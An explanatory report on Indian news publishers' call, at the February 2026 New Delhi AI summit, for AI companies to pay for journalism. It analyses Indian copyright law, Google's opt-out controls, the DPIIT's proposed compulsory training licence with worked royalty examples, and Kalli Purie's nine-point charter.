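# Indian news publishers' demand for payment from AI companies at the 2026 New Delhi AI summit

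## How AI companies use news, and what Indian copyright law says about copying

On 16 February 2026, executives of India's largest news groups said in a session at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that AI companies should pay for the journalism their systems use. The Digital News Publishers Association (DNPA), which represents the online arms of large Indian news organisations, hosted the session, according to NDTV's *Editorial Responsibility Can't Be Automated* (2026).

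Under present Indian law, whether an AI company owes publishers payment depends on how it uses their articles. These companies run large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and produce new text. A company can copy an article into the stored text used to train its model. It can also fetch the article when a user asks a question and show the user an AI-written summary. The same article may go through all these steps, and the law may treat them differently.

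### One article, three uses

Suppose an AI company wants to train a model on NDTV's report of the session, which is a few hundred words long. A program downloads the page, and the company strips out menus and advertisements and saves the text along with a vast number of other pages. Training software then cuts the text into short pieces, makes the model predict each piece from the ones before it, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. In this process, the company has copied the whole article at least once and kept it at least for a time.

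The finished model consists of those numbers, not a collection of articles, although models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them. Users normally see nothing of NDTV's page. If someone asks about the summit months later, the model may answer that publishers held a session there, without linking to or mentioning NDTV. NDTV gains no reader, and its server records show only an automated download.

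Training ends at some date, so the model contains no information about later events. This is a serious gap for news, and AI companies fill it with retrieval, which means fetching current web pages when a user asks a question so that the model can use them in its answer. The system turns the question into one or more searches, picks pages from the results and gives the model all or part of their text along with the question. Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, uses the term "query fan-out" for sending out several related searches for one question. The system copies the text of NDTV's page to write this one answer, and the model's numbers do not change. The answer usually comes with links, and NDTV gets a visit if the user follows the one to its page.

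In the end, the user reads an AI summary, an AI-written answer in a search engine or chatbot that restates what publishers' pages say. Google runs two services of this kind. AI Overviews puts a summary with source links above the ordinary search results, and AI Mode is a separate conversational page that returns a single combined answer (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*). In June 2026, Google reported in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over one billion.

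A summary of NDTV's report might repeat only its facts (the DNPA held a session at the summit on a Monday) or follow its sentences closely. The difference hardly matters to the publisher commercially, because a reader who has learned enough from the summary has no reason to open the page, and NDTV loses the chance to sell advertising against that visit. Google disputes this pessimistic view. It says that AI Overviews lead people to a greater diversity of websites, and that those who click through are more likely to spend time there.

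NDTV's report has its own AI summary at the top of the page, with three bullet points and a question to readers about whether it helped. This is technically much the same as a summary in a search engine, but people reading it are already on NDTV's site.

### Crawlers and the robots.txt file

Crawlers are programs that collect web pages by following links and downloading what they find. A publisher can give them instructions in robots.txt, a plain text file on its website that names particular crawlers and lists the parts of the site they should not fetch. The file is only a convention, so a crawler that ignores it can still download an open page unless the publisher blocks the crawler on its own server or puts the page behind a paywall. Adding a rule also does not remove text that a company has already collected.

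OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses separately named crawlers for training and for search, so a publisher can in principle block the first and allow the second. The choice has been much harder with Google, which uses one crawler, Googlebot, to gather pages for both ordinary results and AI answers. A publisher that blocks Googlebot also loses its normal place in Search. Google offers other controls, and Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* explains how little they overlap.

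| Control | What it stops | What it costs the publisher, or leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule against Googlebot | Google's crawling of the page, for ordinary results and AI answers alike | The page's normal listing in Search |
| "nosnippet" instruction in the page | Use of the page's text in AI Overviews | The preview text under its link in ordinary results |
| Google-Extended entry in robots.txt | Training of future Gemini models (Gemini is Google's language model), and retrieval in the Gemini app | No cost in Search, but AI Overviews and AI Mode can still use the page |
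| Search Console setting, new in June 2026 | Use of the site in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Google's Discover feed | All links and visits from those features; training continues |

PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* points out that Google's existing crawlers fetch a page regardless of the Google-Extended entry, which only governs what Google does with the text afterwards. The entry is easy to misread because its name looks like a crawler's.

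The publishers who met in New Delhi in February 2026 had no way to opt out of Google's AI Overviews and still keep an ordinary search listing with preview text. In January, Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* said the company was still "exploring updates" that would let sites opt out of its AI answers. Google began testing an opt-out setting with British sites in June, the same week the UK's competition regulator ordered it to provide one, and some accounts outside Britain had the setting from July.

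Publishers that opt out through the new setting may also disappear from some of Google's "Top Stories" boxes. NewzDash, a firm that sells news-tracking data, found that the box was inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of the American trending-news results where it appeared. The firm's founder expects sites that opt out to vanish from those boxes too, but Google has not confirmed this. These controls let publishers refuse fully or partly, but they don't provide the payment demanded in New Delhi.

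### What the Copyright Act protects

India's Copyright Act 1957 gives the owner of a literary work, including a news article, several exclusive rights. The most relevant here is the right under section 14(a)(i) to reproduce the work in any material form. Since a 1994 amendment, this has expressly included storing the work in any medium by electronic means. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a commentary on the Delhi case between the news agency ANI and OpenAI, notes that the provision does not distinguish between temporary and permanent storage. An AI company that saves an NDTV article for training and deletes it a month later has still made a copy. Under section 51, copying without permission infringes copyright whatever its purpose, unless an exception in section 52 applies.

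Copyright, however, protects expression and does not cover facts. A rival outlet may report without permission that the DNPA held a session on 16 February, because NDTV's reporter did not create that fact, but it may not copy NDTV's paragraphs. Where two texts share facts but differ in wording, Indian courts compare the works as a whole, following the Supreme Court's decision in *R.G. Anand v. Delux Films*. Some overlap is unavoidable in news.

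Publishers' copyright claim is clearest at the training stage, where the company copies the full text, but no reader sees the result and the lost income is hard to show. The AI summary is the use that can directly draw readers away, but it may take nothing that copyright protects if it restates facts in new words. Retrieval falls somewhere between the two, because the system briefly copies the page's text to write an answer that may contain none of its sentences.

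The exception on which AI developers rely is section 52(1)(a). It permits "a fair dealing with any work, not being a computer programme", for any of these purposes:

- private or personal use, including research;
- criticism or review, whether of that work or of another;
- news reporting on current events and affairs, which also covers reports of public lectures.

In 2012, Parliament added an Explanation stating that storing a work in an electronic medium for the purposes named in the clause does not infringe copyright.

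A defendant therefore has to show both that the copying served a listed purpose and that it was fair. The Act does not define fair dealing. Training is neither criticism nor news reporting in any ordinary sense, so the argument is about the words on private use and research. The two sides can dispute whether copying is "private" when a company does it to build a product for millions of customers, and whether software can do "research". Publishers can say that the clause was meant for students and scholars. Developers can answer that its text does not exclude companies or commercial purposes, and that Parliament limited clause (ad) of the same section to non-commercial personal use, so it could have written a similar limit here. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court provisionally accepted OpenAI's reading.

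American law leaves the list of permitted purposes open. Under Section 107 of the US Copyright Act, fair use for purposes "such as" criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research does not infringe copyright. Because these are only examples, an American judge can accept a purpose that Congress did not foresee in 1976. The judge then weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on its market. An Indian judge must fit the copying under a purpose that Parliament listed, even if the copying is harmless and useful. An American ruling that AI training is fair use therefore doesn't settle whether training falls under a listed purpose in India, though its reasoning on fairness may carry over.

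The contrast between American fair use and Indian fair dealing is not that sharp. Fair use grew out of English fair dealing cases through an 1841 judgment, and Band and Gerafi (2013) observed that the fair dealing statutes of many countries had come to resemble the American one. A broad reading of "research" would move Indian law some way toward American law without any change to the Act.

### The publishers' association and its case against Google

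Ten media companies founded the DNPA in September 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. They were the broadcaster NDTV, the India Today Group, and the publishers of the Times of India, the Hindustan Times, the Indian Express, Dainik Jagran, Dainik Bhaskar, Amar Ujala, Malayala Manorama and Eenadu. The founders said they together served 70% of India's online audience (NDTV, 2018). Their stated aims were credible news in all languages, self-regulation, and promoting members' business and editorial interests. Any online news publisher may apply to join, and by 2022 The News Minute listed the broadcaster ABP as a member.

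In 2021 the association complained to the Competition Commission of India, the national antitrust regulator, about Google's conduct in search and advertising. The DNPA said that more than half of the traffic to news sites came through search engines, chiefly Google. It said publishers received only 51% of what advertisers spent, on terms that Google set alone and did not explain, and nothing for snippets, the lines of text that Google shows with a link. It also said that "zero-click" searches, in which the user finds the answer on the results page and goes no further, had risen from 50% of searches in June 2019 to 65% in 2020.

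In its *Order under Section 26(1) of the Competition Act, 2002*, dated 7 January 2022, the Competition Commission of India took most of this seriously but did not adopt every number. Traffic data for a few DNPA members showed that search engines supplied 25% to 77% of visits, depending on the publisher. On advertising, the Commission cited a British study that put publishers' share at about 65%, well above the DNPA's figure. It still made a provisional (prima facie) finding that Google was dominant in search and had imposed unfair terms, and it told its investigation arm to report within 60 days.

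The Commission accepted that snippets may widen a publisher's reach. But it said that when a snippet already answers the query, the publisher earns nothing, while Google can still sell advertising on the results page. Publishers make essentially the same complaint about AI summaries, which are much longer than snippets.

The investigation has taken years rather than 60 days, partly because more complaints were added to the case. In October 2022 the Competition Commission of India (2022) added a similar complaint by the News Broadcasters & Digital Association, and Outlook Business' *CCI Agrees to Probe Google’s AdTech Stack Over Start-ups' Complaint* lists further additions from the Indian Newspaper Society and a technology entrepreneur. The regulator added a start-up alliance's complaint on 1 August 2025. Google had argued that this complaint would add nothing new to an investigation already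 three years old. The regulator replied in its *Order under Section 26(1) of the Competition Act, 2002* (2025) that Google had not even suggested the investigation was in its last stages.

Google denies the advertising allegations. It told the Commission that its fees are transparent, that publishers freely combine its tools with rivals' tools, and that publishers receive most of the money when an advertisement passes through Google's services for both buyers and sellers. The Commission appears not to have issued a final decision by early December 2026. A decision against Google could change its terms with publishers, but it would not settle whether training on their articles infringes copyright.

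### Which department decides

The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), part of the Ministry of Commerce and Industry, is responsible for copyright. An amendment to the Copyright Act, including any scheme to make AI companies pay for training, would start there. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy and organised the February summit. Its rules cover matters such as AI-generated content on social media. *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that, just before the summit, MeitY ordered platforms to take down flagged material within three hours and to label synthetic content permanently.

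The publishers made their demand at an event run by the ministry that promotes and regulates AI, but a different department, DPIIT, had the power to propose changes to copyright law. DPIIT had published its own proposal ten weeks earlier.

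## The government's December 2025 proposal for a compulsory licence

DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper published on 8 December 2025, proposes letting AI companies train on every copyrighted work they can lawfully access in return for a share of their revenue, with no right for owners to refuse. The paper is a draft for public comment and has no legal force. Three days after its publication, Himani Pande, the DPIIT official who chaired the committee behind it, said the government was working to change copyright law within three years, according to LexisNexis' *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025).

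### The committee and its starting point

DPIIT formed the committee on 28 April 2025 and asked it whether existing copyright law could deal with generative AI. Its eight members were government officials and outside experts, including representatives of Nasscom, India's technology industry trade body.

The committee consulted technology companies and copyright owners separately. The technology companies included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian start-ups. Most of them wanted a law allowing training on copyrighted works without permission or payment, and a few would have let owners opt out. The copyright owners included the DNPA, the News Broadcasters & Digital Association, music companies and film producers. All of them wanted voluntary licensing, which lets an owner refuse an AI company's request. Neither group asked for a compulsory licence, but MeitY supported one in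 writing, so it and DPIIT broadly agreed before the summit opened.

The committee did not decide whether training infringes copyright under current law. The Delhi High Court, which later disagreed with the paper, was already hearing ANI's case against OpenAI, but the committee did not want to wait for the outcome. An interim ruling would set no precedent, appeals could take years, and India's other High Courts could rule differently.

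DPIIT's committee also saw little use in widening the fair dealing exception. A developer would still have to prove in each case that its copying was fair, and judges can disagree about that even under a broad rule. In 2025 two judges of the same federal court in California ruled for AI developers in similar cases about books, but they disagreed about whether a flood of AI-written works could count as harm to the market for the originals.

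### Why the committee rejected the alternatives

The technology companies mainly asked for a text and data mining exception, which would let them copy works for computer analysis without permission. Japan and Singapore have such exceptions, which cover commercial use and do not let copyright owners opt out. The committee objected that owners would get nothing while AI products competed with their work. It expected people to create less as a result, which would eventually leave AI developers short of good new material too.

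Economists disagree about this prediction, and the working paper gives both sides. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel argued that payment for training would be a windfall, because newspapers already produce their articles for readers and would not produce more if AI companies paid them. The reply, from a study for the international recording industry's trade body, was that AI output can take sales from the originals and that developers need a steady supply of new work. The first point is more relevant to news, because AI companies can get the fresh reporting they need through retrieval, without training on it.

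The committee presented little evidence that newspapers had lost income. It cited research showing a 30% fall in writing jobs after ChatGPT's release, but that research counted postings on an online freelancing platform.

An exception with an opt-out, as in the European Union, did not satisfy the committee either. Many small creators would not know they had to opt out. An instruction on a publisher's site does not bind someone who copies the article from another site, and once a copy has lost its identifying data, the owner cannot regain control of it. Owners also could not check whether companies respected their choice unless developers disclosed their training data in detail, which the committee thought too heavy a burden.

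DPIIT's committee also objected to opt-outs because it feared that too many owners would use them, leaving developers with narrow and biased data. This is in tension with its first complaint, that opt-outs were too weak to protect creators. Both can be true if large owners opt out and small ones stay in without knowing it. But then the committee's concern for small creators is a reason to pay them, and does not explain why large publishers should lose the right to refuse.

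Voluntary licensing gives owners the most control. Publishers pointed to OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press, News Corp and Le Monde as proof that it works. The committee replied that no developer could negotiate with perhaps a billion copyright owners. It added that some owners would hold out for high prices, and that new companies would face costs that established ones had avoided by collecting their data earlier.

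To show the scale of the problem, the committee said the internet would hold 175 zettabytes of information by 2025. The figure is from a 2018 forecast by the research firm IDC of all the data the world would create, including video and sensor readings. The working paper also cites a survey of more than 444 text datasets for language models, which together held 774.5 terabytes, less than a hundred-millionth of the IDC figure. The number of owners is still a serious obstacle to negotiating with blogs, forums and small websites. It is a much weaker argument against negotiating with large news groups, which are few and already have an association.

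The committee then considered collective licensing, where a society negotiates for its members. In the extended version, the law lets the society license non-members' works too, though their owners can withdraw them. The US Copyright Office had suggested the extended version as a fallback if ordinary licensing failed, and preferred it to a compulsory licence because rates fixed by government are hard to undo. The committee thought the societies could use their bargaining power to demand too much. It also noted that many kinds of work have no society. India has four registered copyright societies, for sound recordings, films, music and lyrics, and scripts, and none of them covers news articles.

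This left statutory licensing, in which the law grants permission and a public body or court sets the price. India already has such licences for cover versions of songs and for broadcasting. In broadcasting, though, setting a rate takes years, and the user has to find, notify and pay each owner. The committee therefore kept the automatic permission, added a single collecting body and called the result a "hybrid model".

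### How the licence would work

If Parliament enacted the scheme, an AI company that wanted to train a model on NDTV's report of the summit session would first need lawful access to the article. If NDTV's page were open to everyone, the company could download the article. If it were behind a paywall, the company would have to pay for access and could not get around the technical protection. The working paper does not settle whether a crawler that ignores robots.txt has lawful access, or whether a publisher may refuse to sell an AI company a subscription.

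Once the company has the article, the mandatory blanket licence applies automatically. The company doesn't have to contact NDTV or negotiate a price, and NDTV cannot refuse the licence or withdraw the article later.

A company would owe nothing while building a model. Once it commercialises the system, it would pay an annual royalty, set as a percentage of its gross global revenue from the system, excluding taxes. The committee also wrote of payment once a system "generates profits", but its proposed rule uses revenue, so a company running at a loss would still pay. MeitY wanted to exempt companies below a minimum revenue, but most of the committee considered this unnecessary because a small company would owe little.

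A committee appointed by the central government would set the percentage. It would consist of senior officials and legal, economic and technical experts, with one member from the collecting body and one representing AI developers. It would review the rate every three years, and either side could challenge it in court. DPIIT's committee proposed no figure, but it mentioned an Indian precedent in which FM radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. A company that trained partly on its own material would pay a lower rate.

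Companies that have already trained their models would also have to pay if they earn money from those models. The committee wanted to compensate copyright owners for past use and to stop established companies from gaining an advantage over new ones. It did not say whether the royalty would also apply to revenue from earlier years. The lawful access condition would apply only to future conduct, and courts would judge past conduct under existing law.

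The money would go to the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), a non-profit body that associations of copyright owners would form and the government would designate. Each developer would give CRCAT a summary of its training data, stating the types of work, the kinds of source and their nature, such as news or literature, but would not have to list individual articles. CRCAT would use these summaries to divide the royalty between classes of work, such as text, music and film.

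CRCAT would have one member organisation for each class of work. Newspapers would share the literary works organisation with novelists, textbook publishers and others. That organisation would keep a register of works, open to members and non-members. NDTV, for example, would have to register its articles to be paid for them. It would also give their publication dates, so that it could not be paid for an article's use in a model trained before the article appeared.

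Each organisation would decide by majority vote how to divide its money. It could pay the same amount for every registered work, or pay more for works it considered valuable. In the committee's example of the second method, 40% of a work's score would come from website traffic, 30% from how often others had licensed it, and the rest from citations, awards and social media attention. The highest-scoring group of works would share 60% of the money, the middle group 30% and the lowest group 10%.

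If a company adapted a model using only news, royalties from that model would go only to owners who had registered news. If a class of work had no organisation to receive its money, CRCAT would hold the money for three years and then put it into a welfare fund for that class.

If a company denied using other people's content, an owner with a plausible case could sue, and the company would have to prove it had not used the owner's content. The committee decided against barring injunctions, so if a developer refused to pay, a court could still order it to stop.

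### An example with invented figures

Every figure in this example is invented. An AI company earns Rs 500 billion a year worldwide from its model, and the royalty rate is 1%, so the company pays CRCAT Rs 5 billion. News receives 5% of that, or Rs 250 million. Owners have registered 10 million news articles, which all earn the same amount, so each earns Rs 25. A newspaper with 200,000 registered articles, 2% of the total, receives Rs 5 million, or about $56,000 at 90 rupees to the dollar. It would receive a similar payment from each AI company of that size, before CRCAT and the member organisation deduct their costs.

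The table changes one figure at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Figure | In the example | Other possible values | What the newspaper would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty rate | 1% | 0.5% to 2% | Rs 2.5 million to Rs 10 million |
| News's share of the royalty | 5% | 0.5% to 20% | Rs 0.5 million to Rs 20 million |
| Newspaper's share of registered news | 2% | 0.5% to 4% | Rs 1.25 million to Rs 10 million |
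| Revenue that counts | Rs 500 billion worldwide | Rs 25 billion, earned in India only | Rs 0.25 million |

News's share of the royalties is probably the most important figure the committee left open. The royalty rate will attract more attention, but it has a precedent in radio and is limited by what AI companies can pay, while news's share has no similar guide. CRCAT would divide the money according to how much each class of work was used in training, but the committee did not say how to measure use. Measuring by file size would give nearly everything to video, whereas counting works would give short news items a large share.

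The same problem arises among literary works. If every work received equal payment, a 200-word news item would earn as much as a novel, and book publishers would have good reason to vote against that. The newspaper's income would therefore depend heavily on a vote in an organisation that does not yet exist.

The last row of the table shows the biggest fall. The committee chose global revenue there, but Parliament could change that. The newspaper's share could also shrink if foreign publishers registered. The committee spoke of sharing revenue with creators from India, but it opened registration to any copyright owner, and international copyright treaties generally require India to treat foreign authors like its own.

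### Publishers' objections

In comments sent in January 2026, publishers objected to losing their right to consent and to having no way to withdraw their work. They also raised concerns about foreign investment and security. The News Broadcasters & Digital Association had already told the committee in July 2025 that companies should need an owner's agreement before using a work. The DNPA had said that an opt-out would not excuse past copying and that publishers could not check whether anyone respected it.

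DPIIT's committee argued that if owners could refuse consent, developers would lack data, and start-ups would suffer most. It added that, in return, every owner who registered would be paid without having to bargain. This is worth a lot to a small website that no AI company would ever contact, but much less to a large newspaper that might get a better price by itself. ANI had made this point to the committee, saying that AI developers were already signing contracts with the Financial Times and the Associated Press and that Indian companies should not be left out.

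Publishers would keep some bargaining power because they could still sell archives that are not online, or faster and better organised access to their articles. But a developer that can train on all open pages at a fixed price would have less reason to buy either.

The working paper does not answer concerns about foreign investment and security. India limits foreign ownership of digital news companies to 26%, while the licence would let foreign AI companies train on those companies' work with no similar limit. That may be a reason to put conditions on who can use the licence, but not obviously to reject payment for training.

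### The technology industry's case

Nasscom dissented formally on 17 August 2025, before the committee finished its paper. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* names Sudipto Banerjee as Nasscom's representative on the committee. Nasscom wanted a text and data mining exception for commercial and non-commercial training, as long as the developer had lawful access to the material. The exception would still apply if a source contained infringing copies, provided the developer did not know about them and, for riskier sources, had no reasonable grounds to suspect them.

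Nasscom, which represents the technology industry, proposed letting copyright owners refuse the use of their work, a right the committee's majority wanted to remove. Publishers could opt out through a machine-readable notice on open pages and through contract terms for pages behind a paywall. Those who did not opt out would receive no payment.

Nasscom argued that copyright exists to stop people from unfairly copying original expression and sharing it with the public, whereas a model in training uses the text only for computation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group, made much the same argument in comments filed on 4 February, and asked India to state in the Copyright Act that analysing data to train a model is a "non-expressive use" (CCIA, 2026).

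The committee was not convinced. It pointed out that developers copy and store whole works to carry out this analysis, and that an American judge had described the patterns a model learns as products of creative expression. The disagreement is partly about what copyright is for. If it only protects the public sale of an author's words, training on an article does little harm as long as the model never repeats it. But it doesn't matter much that the copying is private if copyright also gives authors a share in valuable new uses of their work.

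Nasscom and several large technology companies called the plan difficult or even impossible to carry out, according to Sharma's *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan* (2025). Nasscom also called forced royalties a "tax on innovation", according to LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025).

A 2025 study for the European Parliament, which the committee itself used, gives some support to the comparison with a tax. Its economic modelling showed that users, not AI companies, would bear most of the cost of royalties. The study still favoured compulsory licensing in most of its calculations, because it gave developers broad access to data and creators a reason to keep working. It recommended the lowest rate that would keep up the supply of new work. To follow this advice, an Indian rate-setter would need to know how much more journalism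 a given royalty would produce, and the committee offered no estimate.

Takshashila (2026), an Indian policy research institution, proposed a compromise that would allow AI companies to train on public pages unless the owner opts out, and leave them to negotiate for private data collections. Large publishers with good archives could benefit, but small sites with open pages would probably earn nothing, which is the outcome the committee most wanted to prevent.

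### Legal doubts

The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at Jindal Global Law School raised some of the most detailed legal objections. Its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* said the committee had proposed a remedy without first showing that training is illegal. If training is fair dealing, a developer needs no licence and has nothing to pay for. The committee had expressly left this question open, but its scheme works only if developers need the licence or the law makes them pay anyway. The centre acknowledged that Parliament could require payment even for fair dealing, but the royalty would then be harder to describe as compensation for infringement.

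The centre's point about territory looks more damaging, because India's Copyright Act applies to acts in India. A company that downloads articles, stores them and trains its model on servers abroad may not infringe Indian copyright during training, even if it later sells the model to millions of Indians. It would then not need India's licence and could avoid the royalty, while Indian start-ups that train at home would have to pay. The scheme might therefore collect money mainly from the companies it was meant to help, and encourage others to train abroad.

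DPIIT's committee recognised that enforcement would be harder against a developer based abroad, but did not solve this problem. One solution would be to require payment from any company that sells an AI product in India, wherever it trained the product. The committee argued that India's importance as a market justified a payment, but this supports a royalty on Indian revenue better than one on global revenue. In the invented example, charging the royalty only on Indian revenue would cut the newspaper's income from Rs 5 million to Rs 250,000.

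The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation is also worried about the treatment of past training. The licence would cover past training without applying the lawful access condition to it. A company that had trained on pirated copies might therefore pay the royalty and escape an infringement claim that the owner could otherwise have won. The committee wanted courts to deal with past conduct under existing law. The centre replied that courts might have to treat the training as licensed once Parliament had licensed it retroactively. Clear drafting could fix this, for instance by excluding unlawfully obtained works.

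Publishers may also react by moving more articles behind paywalls, which would cut off ordinary readers as well as AI companies. To avoid this, the centre suggested letting owners opt out of the compulsory licence. It reasoned that fewer would opt out than under the European exception, because those who stayed in would be paid. The committee had quoted a European draft that combined payment with opt-outs, but it did not assess that approach. Combining the two seems the most promising compromise between the committee and the publishers, although it would revive the committee's worry about gaps in the data.

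The centre doubts that small owners, whom the committee most wanted to help, would get much. Millions of creators might share the royalty, leaving each with too little to affect whether they keep working. In the invented example, a local news site with 1,000 registered articles would receive Rs 25,000 a year from one AI company if every article earned the same.

The committee's other method could be far worse for that site. Suppose 10% of the articles are in the top group, 30% in the middle and 60% at the bottom, and the groups share the Rs 250 million in the proportions the committee suggested. Each top article would earn Rs 150 and each bottom article about Rs 4. The local site would receive around Rs 4,200 if all its articles were at the bottom, while a newspaper with 200,000 articles at the top would receive Rs 30 million. The suggested score rises with web traffic and past licensing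 deals, which large publishers are more likely to have.

The committee admitted that the collecting organisations would struggle at first with fake claims, duplicate entries and distribution. It expected them to improve over a few years with better technology and staff, and thought it wrong to deny creators payment just because paying them was hard. That is a fair answer on administration, but better technology would not make the payments larger.

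The government has also changed its position on whether new law is needed. In February 2024 the Ministry of Commerce and Industry considered existing law adequate and said AI developers needed permission for commercial uses outside fair dealing. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique from the Indian law blog SpicyIP, contrasts this with the December 2025 paper. It also criticises the committee for proposing new rights without examining the duties and liabilities that come with them.

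### The licence covers training only

The mandatory licence would not cover AI summaries. DPIIT's committee limited its first paper to the use of works in training and left liability for infringing output to a second paper, which was due about two months later and is now overdue. The committee did not discuss retrieval. It mentioned a model "fine-tuned or augmented" with news in a passage about dividing royalties, but did not explain "augmented". This is weak evidence that the licence would permit retrieval.

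If Parliament adopted the scheme as written, NDTV could not stop an AI company from training on its open pages. It could still block the company's retrieval crawler, negotiate a separate price for retrieval, or sue if it thought an answer copied too much. Ordinary copyright law would still apply to retrieval and to the AI's answers.

The royalty itself would be harder to separate from AI answers, because it is a share of revenue from the whole AI system, including what users pay for answers that may rely on retrieval and the advertising shown beside them. The committee did not explain which revenue would count for a company such as Google, whose search engine also earns money from ordinary results. Google could argue that only a small part of its search revenue comes from the model, while publishers could respond that the summaries now support the whole business.

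The committee argued that creators were losing income and quoted the News Broadcasters & Digital Association's complaint that AI systems produce "real-time summaries or responses" that compete with publishers for revenue. The committee used this harm, which comes from the answers users see, to justify a payment for training, but it proposed no rule on the summaries themselves.

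## The publishers' session of 16 February 2026

Executives of five large Indian news groups asked AI companies for payment, credit and openness about how AI systems use news. They spent much of the rest of the session on trust and on AI in their own newsrooms. The session took place ten weeks after DPIIT published its working paper and gave the executives a public chance to say whether they would accept a compulsory licence, but none of them mentioned it, according to the published accounts.

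The DNPA convened the session at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, on the first day of the five-day summit, under the title "AI and Media: Opportunities, Responsible Pathways, and the Road Ahead". It was one of more than 700 sessions on the programme, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *India M&E looks for a place under AI sunshine* (2026).

Ashish Pherwani, a media and entertainment partner at the consultancy EY, chaired the panel. Frontlist's *India AI Impact Summit Media leaders request orderly communication between AI platforms* (2026) lists the organisations represented: the India Today Group, the Dainik Bhaskar Group, the Amar Ujala Group, The Hindu Group, Bennett Coleman (which publishes the Times of India) and the International News Media Association (INMA), a trade body. The list includes no AI company, and no other account names a speaker from one. The heads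 of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were due at the summit that week, but nobody on the panel argued the developers' side.

Kumar's (2026) report in *AI Summit*, on the trade site BestMediaInfo, comes with a video of the full session. Neither the DNPA nor the government appears to have published a transcript, and the short press reports differ on who said what and how strongly.

Two of the outlets that covered the session, NDTV and Business Today, belong to DNPA members. Business Today is part of the India Today Group, whose vice-chairperson was the most prominent speaker. All five Indian groups on the panel are also DNPA members. Most of the other reports come from trade outlets that cover media and advertising, such as BestMediaInfo, exchange4media, MediaNews4U and afaqs!. Neither Indian Printer and Publisher's *Digital news publishers for copyright protection in AI training models* nor Inc42's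 *News Publishers Flag Use Of Copyrighted Materials By AI Giants Without Consent* lists these trade outlets as members, but both lists are incomplete.

### Kalli Purie's nine points

Kalli Purie, vice-chairperson and executive editor-in-chief of the India Today Group, made the most specific demands, which she called a nine-point charter. *Kalli Purie pitches 9-point charter for fair AI use in media* (Shrama, 2026), published in Business Today, gives the points as a numbered list. Three trade outlets printed almost the same list with many of the same quotations, so they may all have worked from one press release. BestMediaInfo (2026) and Kumar are the main sources for Purie's explanations of each point.

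1. *Fair value for journalistic content, with transparency on how AI systems use it.* This is a demand for payment and disclosure. An AI company would have to pay publishers and tell them how it uses, summarises and repackages their work. Purie called fair value "non-negotiable". She does not seem to have said whether a royalty fixed by the government would count as fair. On disclosure she may want more than the summaries of training data that the working paper would require.

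2. *Traceability and attribution as a democratic principle.* This concerns disclosure. AI companies would have to design their systems so that people can see where information comes from, and could not treat a credit as a favour to the publisher. The demand is far easier to meet for retrieval than for training, because a model usually cannot identify which articles in its training data lie behind an answer.

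3. *Recognition of journalism as a public good.* This asks for a status, mainly from the state, and by itself obliges nobody to do anything. Purie argued that society benefits when credible news circulates widely. A government could act on that with subsidies or tax relief. Developers could also use the argument themselves, because AI answers spread news widely too. Publishers would reply that someone has to pay for the reporting first.

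4. *Rewarding stories that deliver social impact.* This is about ranking. Purie said that algorithms mostly favour what spreads fastest, and wanted platforms to promote reporting that serves the public. They would need some way to measure social impact, which is hard. Software can count clicks within seconds, but an investigation that leads to a new law may take years to show its effect.

5. *Real valuation of verified content from credible institutions.* This also concerns ranking, and perhaps payment. Platforms and AI systems would have to stop treating checked reporting and unverified material alike, because editors and fact-checking cost money. Someone would then have to decide which institutions are credible. If the government did so, it would gain power over the press, and if large publishers did, they could shut out small sites and independent reporters.

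6. *Severe penalties for AI hallucinations.* A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact, and Purie objected to people treating such errors as "cute". Penalties would need a law, and a regulator or court to apply it. She proposed no amount and did not say which errors would count. If developers had to pay for every mistake, they might stop answering questions about news. The law would also have to deal with cases where the AI system accurately repeated a publisher's own error.

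7. *Ending the asymmetry of reward and punishment between legacy media and social media platforms.* This too is about penalties, but its target is social media more than AI developers. News organisations work under guidelines and can face consequences for breaking them, Purie said, whereas social platforms see similar breaches every day and suffer much less for them. The state could remove the difference by tightening the rules for platforms or relaxing them for publishers. She seemed to want the first.

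8. *Treating citizens' attention as a rare and finite resource.* This is a principle, and it imposes no particular duty. Purie called the population's attention "the rarest mineral we have". The comparison suggests that companies should pay for what they extract, as mining companies do. But if attention is the mineral, it belongs to readers, and it is not obvious why the payment should go to publishers.

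9. *Reciprocity from the "Magnificent Seven".* The nickname covers Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Purie asked what these companies give back in return for attention and content. The answer could be money, but also visitors, software or training for journalists. Taken literally, the point leaves out OpenAI, the company that ANI had sued in Delhi.

According to Kumar, Purie also made a demand that the numbered lists omit: she wanted technology companies to build labels into their code, so that AI-generated or AI-altered material is marked automatically. She argued that voluntary labelling burdens honest publishers, while "bad actors are never going to say it's AI." Just before the summit, MeitY had ordered platforms to put permanent labels on synthetic content, so this was probably the demand closest to existing Indian rules. However, people who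 run a downloadable model on their own computers may be able to remove built-in labels. The rule would also apply to Purie's own group, which she said uses AI anchors and cloned voices.

The charter is therefore only partly about copyright. DPIIT could propose a law on payment and the disclosure of training data, but ranking, labelling and the treatment of social media are outside its copyright work. Putting the whole charter into effect would require several laws and more than one ministry, or voluntary changes by the companies.

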